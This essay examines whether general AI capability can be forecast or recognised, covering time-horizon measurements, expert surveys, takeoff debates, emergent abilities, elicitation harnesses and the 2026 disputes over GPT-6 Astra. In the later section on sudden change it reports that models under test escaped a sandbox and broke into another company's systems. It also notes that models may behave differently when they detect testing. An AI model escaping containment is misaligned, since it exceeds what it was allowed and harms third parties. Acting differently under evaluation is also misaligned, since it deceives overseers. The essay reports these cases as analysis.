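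Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's measurements badly overstate what models can do in real jobs. He relies mainly on OpenAI's figures for its own researchers, some of which appear in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI's best public model has a horizon of about a week on METR's tasks, but the company's agents failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person a few hours.

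Putting these percentages into the curve above, with k set to 1, gives a horizon of a little under one hour in March and between two and three hours by the autumn. The autumn figure is less than a tenth of METR's estimate for Astra. But the horizon would still have doubled every four or five months, slightly more slowly than METR found. Naam looks instead at the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time and finds much slower growth from June to October. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, which could distort either calculation.

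Naam seems right about the level, but his case about the speed is weaker. Starting from three hours instead of forty would add nearly four doublings, or a little over a year at the current pace. This estimate also treats research as one kind of work, whereas OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

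### A scale without an endpoint

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. It uses a statistical model in which an AI system's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the system's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates both together, so it can compare two systems that never took the same benchmark, as long as results from other systems link the benchmarks they did take. When systems master one benchmark, Epoch AI can add a harder one and continue the same scale.

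On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so it should reach 181 in September 2027. The index measures how fast AI systems are improving, but no score on it marks general capability, so it can't measure how far there is to go. Nobody knows whether a system at 181 could do every job or would still forget everything between sessions.

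Even how fast the index rises depends on who calculates it. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. Anthropic's version has sped up far more. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research explains most of this acceleration.

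People outside Anthropic could hardly have seen the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

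This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the best-informed group knows things that the rest of the field doesn't. Without that information, outsiders could greatly overestimate the time left. If they think some level of capability is four years away at the old pace, a developer moving 1.9 times as fast will reach it in just over two.

### Asking experts for a date

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing an endpoint on a scale, since researchers can ask about AGI directly. But the answers depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, cites a large survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

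A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people can also do every job. The experts' dates for the two should therefore be nearly the same, but they are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. In their first survey, published in 2017, the answers to the same two questions were more than 70 years apart. The experts seem to have had no single date in mind, and their answers seem to have depended on whether the question made them picture tasks or occupations.

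Smaller changes in how a survey words its question can also affect the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked some people how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 50%, and others how likely the event was within a given number of years. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in wording can shift the median by 10 to 15 years under the same definition.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, asked about a more demanding threshold, AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) gave 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert put the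 chance of that at 80%. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would therefore see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so her date for even odds would be later.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts, gave much earlier dates. In July 2026 their median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second question includes a robotics test, so a language model that could do all office work would not be enough to resolve it.

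### Do the forecasts converge?

If the remaining distance to AGI were becoming easier to see, forecasts should converge as AGI approached. Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and projections based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this consistency as a stronger signal than any one method. It is some evidence, but less than it would be if the methods were independent, because the people behind them all saw the same models released and many read one another's forecasts.

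Forecasts can also move in the same direction and remain far apart. In the autumn of 2026, Brockman believed AGI had arrived and Hassabis expected it in two to three years. The Metaculus median was about six years away, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected it to take 24 years or more. Different definitions explain part of this spread. But Sarma and colleagues say substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same, even among people with similar training in the same organisation.

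The predicted dates should also become more stable, because someone who can see how far away something is should find it about one year closer a year later. In Grace and colleagues' surveys, the median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task fell from 38 years away in 2022 to 24 years away in 2023, a drop of 14 years in one year. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and was a good reason to revise the estimate, but such a large revision means that the earlier estimate contained little information about the distance.

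Sarma and colleagues put forecasts of this kind at about five years from 2025, down from an earlier figure of fifty years. By July 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system had lengthened to a little over six years, even though scores on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-2 had risen steeply in the meantime. The robotics requirement may explain why rising scores didn't bring the date closer, or forecasters may have decided they had overreacted earlier.

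No forecast of AGI has come true yet, so we can't use past successes to judge how accurate these forecasts are. Shorter-term predictions about AI can be checked, and several recent ones were too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute says benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Correcting for this caution would move the forecast dates earlier. But OpenAI's figures for real research suggest that high scores translate into less useful work than many forecasters assumed. Correcting for that would move the dates later, and nobody knows which correction should be larger.

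## Could general capability appear without showing in the tests first?

Someone who distrusts every forecast might still expect some warning. A developer will presumably build an AI that can do most cognitive work before it builds one that can do nearly all of it, and people will notice. Christiano (2018) gave a well-known version of this argument in *Takeoff speeds*. He was writing about takeoff, the move from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far surpasses them, and he expected it to be gradual.

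### The slightly worse version

A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so Christiano thought somebody would build a slightly worse AGI before anybody built the full version. He also thought the worse version would change the world almost as much, producing almost as much economic growth and military power. Investors make this more likely. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would only transform the world, and made huge profits in the meantime.

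Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3%, closer to the usual rate, it takes 23 years. Even his "slow" takeoff would therefore be extremely fast, but nobody could miss it. World output hasn't doubled in four years, so the prediction remains untested. Christiano wasn't certain of it, and gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate.

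Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a weaker system would come first, but that it might arrive only hours before the powerful one and do very little. He pointed to Fermi's nuclear pile, which was almost critical an hour before it became critical but was still useless as a source of power. If k, the number of new fissions per fission, is 0.999, the chain dies out after about 1,000 fissions on average, whereas if k is 1.001, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it.

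Yudkowsky's other main example was the evolution of humans. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people, but they have nothing close to a space programme. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, whereas AI developers work hard to make each system as useful as they can. He expected them to look early for any small change that would make a system much more useful, and to sell whatever they found on the way. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because evolution had by chance produced a modest change that made a mind far more general, and AI researchers might do the same.

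Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzees seems right, and developers have sold weaker language models along the way, as he expected. But we can infer from this only that weaker systems come first, not whether the last of them will come five years or five days before general capability.

### A curve without a mark on it

Even smooth progress may give no warning of when an AI system will be good enough to work unchecked. Suppose an insurer uses an AI to process claims and employs people to check every one. The AI's error rate halves each year, from 8% to 4%, then 2%, then 1%. The insurer will dismiss the checkers once their wages cost more than the mistakes they catch. If that happens at 1.5%, the checkers keep their jobs through the third year and lose them in the fourth. Someone who knew the error rate for every year, but not the insurer's costs, couldn't have predicted when the checkers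 would lose their jobs.

A smooth curve rules out a sudden jump in whatever someone is measuring, but it doesn't show where on the curve the threshold lies. The insurer could calculate its threshold, but nobody knows what level of any measured ability would let AI do AI research unaided. METR's time horizons could pass that level while still doubling on schedule.

Christiano's argument and Yudkowsky's conclusion about warnings can therefore both be true. Each system may be only slightly better than the last, and one of those improvements may still take AI past a threshold that nobody had located.

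### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

Some test scores have jumped suddenly instead of rising smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much computation to make the same jump. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

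A list of abilities that AI systems lack can mislead, because an ability that seems to need a new discovery may need only a larger model. Wei and colleagues give an example from a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when it was given one example first. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training was the cause, and suggested building a large model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much training computation.

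A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. On an addition problem, a model that gets three digits out of four right usually scores zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for each correct digit, the scores rose gradually as the models got larger.

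Their point is easiest to see with a longer answer. Suppose a language model writes an answer of 50 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model has the same chance p of getting each token right, regardless of the others, its chance of a correct answer is p⁵⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Average errors in 50 tokens | Chance that all 50 are right | Chance that all 500 are right |
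|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The per-token accuracy in the left-hand column improves in small steps, but the model goes from almost never producing a correct 50-token answer to usually producing one. Anyone who had recorded the per-token accuracy could have predicted this change.

Schaeffer found this reassuring. He told Stanford HAI that larger models perform better, but that nobody had shown the whole to be more than the sum of its parts. He may be right about what happens inside the models, but people often care whether a model can complete a whole task. One false line invalidates a proof, and a program written to break into a computer can fail even if 95% of its code is correct. For such tasks, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure, and a sudden jump in it means a sudden change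 in what the model can do in the world.

The last column of the table shows another difficulty. At 99% accuracy, a model usually succeeds at the short task and almost never at the one ten times longer, so success at the short task is little direct evidence that the longer one will soon be possible. A forecaster can still calculate when the longer task will become possible, but only if she knows how many steps it has and can measure the model's accuracy on each, which nobody can do for a task like running a research laboratory.

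The calculation also assumes that the model never notices a mistake. Suppose a model with 95% accuracy learns to check its work and fixes four out of every five errors. Its effective accuracy rises to 99%, and its success rate on the 50-token task rises from 8% to 61%, even though its first drafts are no better than before. Self-checking would then be the missing piece that lets everything else work, and a forecaster who had tracked only first-draft accuracy would have missed it.

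### Is the scoring rule the whole explanation?

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring rule and thought it only partly explained the jumps. Some jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer that a model could get almost right. They also checked six emergent tasks with a more sensitive measure, the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. This probability improved even among small models whose ordinary scores stayed flat. The ordinary scores had hidden progress, as Schaeffer and colleagues would later argue, but Wei and colleagues couldn't use that progress to predict the model size at which the scores would jump.

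*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple formula that helps to show why. Suppose a model has a hidden score z that depends on its scale s:

z = a log s + b

The model passes a test only when z exceeds some threshold τ. As s grows, z rises smoothly, but the result switches from fail to pass. If researchers can measure z, they can estimate a and b from models that fail. They can't estimate τ from failures alone, because failures show only that τ is no lower than the highest z measured so far. They need to know what passing requires, or wait until a model passes.

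Later experiments found jumps that remained when the scoring rule changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, throughout their training. The researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which gives partial credit for being less wrong. All three began to improve only after the model's loss, its average error at predicting text, had fallen below a certain point.

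This helps forecasters because loss falls very predictably as developers add computing power. Once one model gains an ability at a particular loss, forecasters can estimate when the next model will reach the same loss. But they learn the relevant loss from the first model to have the ability, so the method helps least with an ability that no model has yet.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also used continuous measures and found abrupt changes in much smaller models. Several measures, including the length of the words the models produced and the make-up of their vocabulary, changed at the same time, which would be unlikely if the scoring had caused the changes. Word length in a small model is very different from research ability in a large one, but together with the exam results, these findings suggest that the scoring rule doesn't explain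 every sharp jump.

A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, which gives partial credit to a model that finishes a level with more moves than people need. ARC Prize had expected this to keep models' scores below people's for some time, since even a model that solved a game might need far more exploration. Instead it found a "more binary-like pattern". Once a frontier model works out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Models rarely showed the intermediate stage that ARC Prize had designed the score to detect, in which a model understands the game but plays it clumsily.

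### Three ways to look ahead

Researchers have tried to detect abilities before they show up in ordinary scores. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside a small network they had trained to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours. The network soon memorised the examples it was given but failed on new ones. Much later in training, it suddenly began to get the new ones right.

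Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network did the sums by treating each number as a rotation around a circle and combining the rotations. This let them go back through the training and measure how much of the method the network had at each point. The method had been growing steadily well before the test score improved. That growth was a warning, but only for someone who already knew what to look for, and the researchers knew because they had taken apart a network that could do the task.

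Doing this for a frontier model would mean recognising the early stages of an ability that nobody has seen in its finished form. Researchers can now identify meaningful features inside models with billions of parameters. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

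In a more practical method, described in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on the task they wanted to predict. This made the jump appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. With more training examples, it appeared in even smaller models, so they could work backwards to estimate where it would occur with no extra training. In some cases they correctly predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

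If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, the method gives one year's warning. That might not have been enough for Word in Context, a test on which DeepMind's Chinchilla failed and PaLM succeeded with about five times as much computation. The method also requires many examples with answers. Thousands exist for school mathematics, but nobody has thousands of solved examples of running a research programme for a year.

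In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of about a hundred existing models, without training new ones, and found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences between them. These factors rose smoothly with computing power. Using them, the researchers could predict some supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models, and GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks from its scores on simpler tests.

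This is good evidence that many jumps are less mysterious than they look. But all three methods start with a task that somebody has chosen and can score. They are more useful for predicting when a model will pass a known test than for working out which test it would have to pass to count as generally capable. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, still describes emergent behaviour as hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

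### What can a finished model do?

People often don't know what the current model can do, which makes the next one harder to predict. Finding out depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its abilities through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time.

The harness can make a large difference to a model's score. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

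The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize tested both at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
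|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at the lowest setting when its hidden reasoning was preserved than at the highest setting when it was not. Strangely, it also scored twice as high on the standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. A tester who tried only the "low" setting on that harness would have reported 17.5% for a model that could finish almost everything.

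ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness tests models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a poor way to find the limit of what one can do. The human testers, after all, could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The adapter supplied no hints about the games, so it's hard to argue that it solved them for the model.

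The mix-up makes AI progress look faster than it was. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

Some of that rise was probably possible earlier. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

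OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but its diagnosis fits what ARC Prize later measured with Astra. People who followed only the official results saw a model that could barely play in July and one that beat most of the games five weeks later, so the change looked more sudden than it was.

Strands Agents claims a still larger effect for its open-source harness. It says the harness raised Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%, to 99.95%. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the result would mean much less if the developers had adjusted the harness to games they could already see. If the result holds up on unseen games, a model released in July was already capable of what surprised people in September.

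### When the ability arrives after the model

A model may also score low because nobody has yet invented the technique that would bring out its ability. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, requires no change to the model. Wei and colleagues report that it helped only models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. A researcher who tried it on a small model would have concluded that it didn't work. Another technique, training models to follow written instructions, made Google's smaller models worse and its larger ones better. Other researchers later found a way to make it work in smaller models of a different design. So testers can't assume that a method that fails on today's model will fail on the next, or that a model must be as large as the first one that showed an ability to have that ability too.

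In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues studied techniques that developers apply after the main training, including tools, better prompts, and software that lets a model work through a task in stages. They estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same gain as each technique. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Adding them usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

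At fourfold growth a year, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth and a twentyfold gain about 26. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than new experiments, and each gain applied to particular tasks, so their findings don't justify treating every model as a year or two more advanced. The techniques they surveyed are old, and developers build many of them in from the start. But new ones keep appearing, as the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses show.

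Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. For these reasons, a score is better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't. A company may test a model thoroughly before release and correctly find it below some threshold, but its customers may have better tools for using the model months later. Snell and colleagues could predict ahead by a factor of four in computation at best, so a single technique equivalent to a fivefold increase in computation could use up all of that warning without anyone training a new model.

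## Would general capability be recognised when it arrived?

Even if everyone knew exactly what a model could do, they might still disagree about whether it was AGI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such disagreement is inevitable. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and it changed the world at once. They expect AGI to be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects.

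Narayanan and Kapoor were writing just after OpenAI released o3, a model trained to search the web and use other software as it reasons. The economist Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a future system with the same design but much more skill. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download and run a chess engine. It would also meet some definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developer retrained it, and they expected it to fail badly at many real tasks.

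### Three kinds of definition

Some definitions of AGI depend on its effects, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most paid work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this definition describes the world as much as the system. However capable an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's job if people won't let it run experiments on patients, and no laboratory test can show in advance whether they will.

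This is a good objection to testing a system in isolation, but people can learn something from small trials long before AI spreads through the economy. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly, and lost $62,000 in four months. This failure shows that the system can't yet run a shop reliably, whereas a success would have shown much less about general capability, because most work is different from running that shop.

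Other definitions concern what happens inside a system, such as whether it understands cause and effect. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they use behaviour as a substitute, and engineers then build systems that behave correctly without that understanding. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect systems with uneven abilities to transform the economy long before they resemble people in every respect, so a definition of this kind would be met too late to serve as a warning.

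The most common definitions rely on benchmark scores. They are easy to apply, but they encourage developers to raise the scores without making the systems useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can only meaningfully call a system AGI in retrospect, once they have seen its effects on the world. That follows if AGI matters because of those effects. Researchers who use the psychological definition of Hendrycks and colleagues can score a model on the day it comes out, but they would still have to wait to learn what the score implies for jobs.

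People don't simply know AGI when they see it, because each person pictures the work they know best, and the gap between a clever model and a useful product varies widely from one kind of work to another. A programmer and a travel agent can look at the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and both can be right about their own work.

### Does anything change suddenly?

Failing to recognise AGI would matter less if nothing important happened when it arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, governments or safety. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread because people had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise firms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take about as long.

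They make a similar argument about danger, distinguishing a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (what its surroundings let it affect). People design those surroundings, so they can keep even a very capable system under supervision. Businesses have their own reasons to do this, and regulators can add more.

Events in 2026 show a weakness in this argument. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had decided to give the models that power; they got it because they were good at breaking into computers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI should have built a better sandbox, and the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* made much the same complaint.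 But a sandbox that holds one model may not hold a more capable one, so a system's power depends partly on its capability.

AI research could also have a sudden threshold. If AI systems could do all the work of improving AI, each generation might build a better one faster than people could. Slow adoption would offer little protection, at least at first, because the company that built the system could start using it itself the same day.

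Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would speed up progress without limit. AI already does a good part of AI research, and they expect data collection, computing costs and researchers' habit of crowding into fashionable ideas to remain bottlenecks. But they admit they could be wrong, in which case there might be "some discontinuities in impact", so they want early warning systems for self-improving AI.

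This substantial concession means there may be a threshold after all, and METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research makes that possibility harder to dismiss. But it doesn't make AGI a useful milestone, because a system could meet most definitions of AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting most of those definitions.

### Claims of arrival in 2026

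In February 2026 a group of academics argued in *Nature* that human-level AI was already here. ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* summarises their case. They defined general intelligence as ability that is broad enough across many fields and deep enough in each. They didn't require it to be perfect, cover everything, work as a human mind does or exceed the best people, since no person meets all those standards. They thought language models had already passed two levels of evidence, one consisting of ordinary conversation and school exams and the other of expert work such as competition mathematics and complex programming.

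Their evidence included the Turing test. In an experiment in March 2025, people who chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 judged it to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the real humans to be human. Etzioni had expected human-level AI to exist by the time a machine passed this test. After GPT-4.5 passed, most experts did not conclude that human-level AI existed. In a survey published the same month, 76% of AI researchers thought enlarging existing systems was unlikely to produce it.

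The philosopher Edward Feser replied that the academics had never seriously defined intelligence. In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, Briggs quotes Feser's complaint that their case came down to "a stale appeal to the Turing test". Feser thinks the test can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever imitation. It shows what would lead us to call a machine intelligent, not what would make it intelligent.

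Some academics have argued that we can't see intelligence directly in machines or in other people, so we have to infer it from what they say and do. If an alien spoke to us sensibly by radio, we would consider it intelligent without waiting to examine its body.

Feser's distinction matters a great deal to a philosopher of mind but less to someone planning precautions, because a perfect imitation of an AI researcher would produce the same new models as a real one. A more practical problem with the academics' inference is that human abilities tend to occur together. A person who can write complex software can usually remember to pay the rent too. The San Francisco shop suggests that we can't assume this about a machine, so evidence that would easily establish general capability in a person may not establish it in a model.

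The next round of claims came with GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September, Brockman told reporters that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, which he called a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He also said that AGI had come "in bits and pieces", in the words of Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted.

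Brockman, OpenAI's president, was as well placed as anyone to recognise the threshold, but he couldn't say which model had crossed it. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he said it might have been Astra, the model before it or the one after. At the launch, he guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to about that time, and possibly to Astra. He believes that AGI is real and that his company has built it, yet he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people will have to date it in retrospect.

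Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of the firm that built the data centre, who had called its home town of Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. OpenAI's official account never used the term "AGI".

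Huang had also said this before. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, published in the spring, mentions that he and the physicist who coined the term "AGI" had recently said it was already here. Either Huang was wrong then, or AGI arrived before Astra did.

On the same Sunday, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and his argument didn't depend on whether Astra was AGI.

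*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that investors didn't care about the announcement. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no one can act on a declaration of AGI. But investors had had three days to study Astra's results, and they knew that Huang profits from optimism about AI. They may have ignored his announcement because they had already responded to the model.

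### Who gets to mark the exam?

ARC Prize, whose puzzles provided the most striking evidence for Astra, declined to call it AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, one of ARC Prize's reasons is that the puzzles take place in closed worlds with fixed rules and don't capture how open-ended the real world is. This was broadly consistent with its earlier statements. When ARC Prize launched the test, its co-founder François Chollet said a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, and in September ARC Prize said Astra had made meaningful progress. The promise that the test would show when AGI had arrived came from Semafor's headline.

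Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. He said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question by "corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed as a test. They had agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of a system's generality.

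Forrester, a consultancy, thinks AGI has arrived in a barely competent form. It accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped write the psychological definition but now relies on the ten tasks, some of which look more like superintelligence. The charge is only partly fair. Marcus and Brundage published their list before Astra existed, so he didn't invent it to exclude Astra. But three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, and a system that did the other seven perfectly would still need to do one of those three, which hardly any human could.

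The AGI Society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or a standard of evidence. It then tried to compare Astra's results with a broader range of proposed tests, going back to Turing's 1950 paper.

Many of the proposals had no result for Astra. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design, the society cited evidence from earlier GPT models. Steve Wozniak's coffee test, also on the list, requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Whether failing it should count against a language model depends on whether general intelligence needs a body, which people disagree about.

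Astra's results on practical work were mixed. It scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating whole workflows. The society also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

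The comparison didn't settle the question. Reporters disagreed about which definition Brockman had in mind. The Next Web thought he meant systems generally smarter than humans, while Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* judged Astra by the charter's standard of paid work.

Huxiu concludes from the continuing disagreement that AI hasn't crossed the threshold, because people would have stopped arguing if it had. That would be a good inference if AGI arrived in a sudden, obvious event. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people would argue before, during and after its arrival, so the disagreement is evidence only that they use different definitions.

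The dispute continued after the launch. Musser reports that Ben Goertzel, who had helped to popularise the term, tried Astra and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do. He thought it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, wants a system that learns much better than people do from much less reading. By that standard, a model that needs most of the internet for training isn't close to general capability.

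### Near the Bay Area, or nowhere in particular

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the approach to AGI to a drive to the Bay Area. The destination is clear from far away, but as the driver gets closer, people start to disagree about where the Bay Area begins. On this reading, the dispute over Astra is a sign that AGI is near. Nobody argued about whether Deep Blue was AGI, because it was clearly far from it.

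The comparison also implies that the disagreement should end as systems become more capable. A driver who keeps going will reach the middle of San Francisco, where everyone agrees she is in the Bay Area. Similarly, almost everyone would agree that a system was generally capable if it could learn like a person, do nearly every job and run a laboratory. But anyone who wanted to take a precaution before AI reached general capability would have to choose a threshold while people still disagreed about where it should be.

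A less comfortable reading is that "AGI" never referred to a single thing. The definitions measure different things, and they seemed to agree only because no system came near satisfying any of them. If so, AI might never satisfy all the definitions, or it might satisfy some of them decades before the others.

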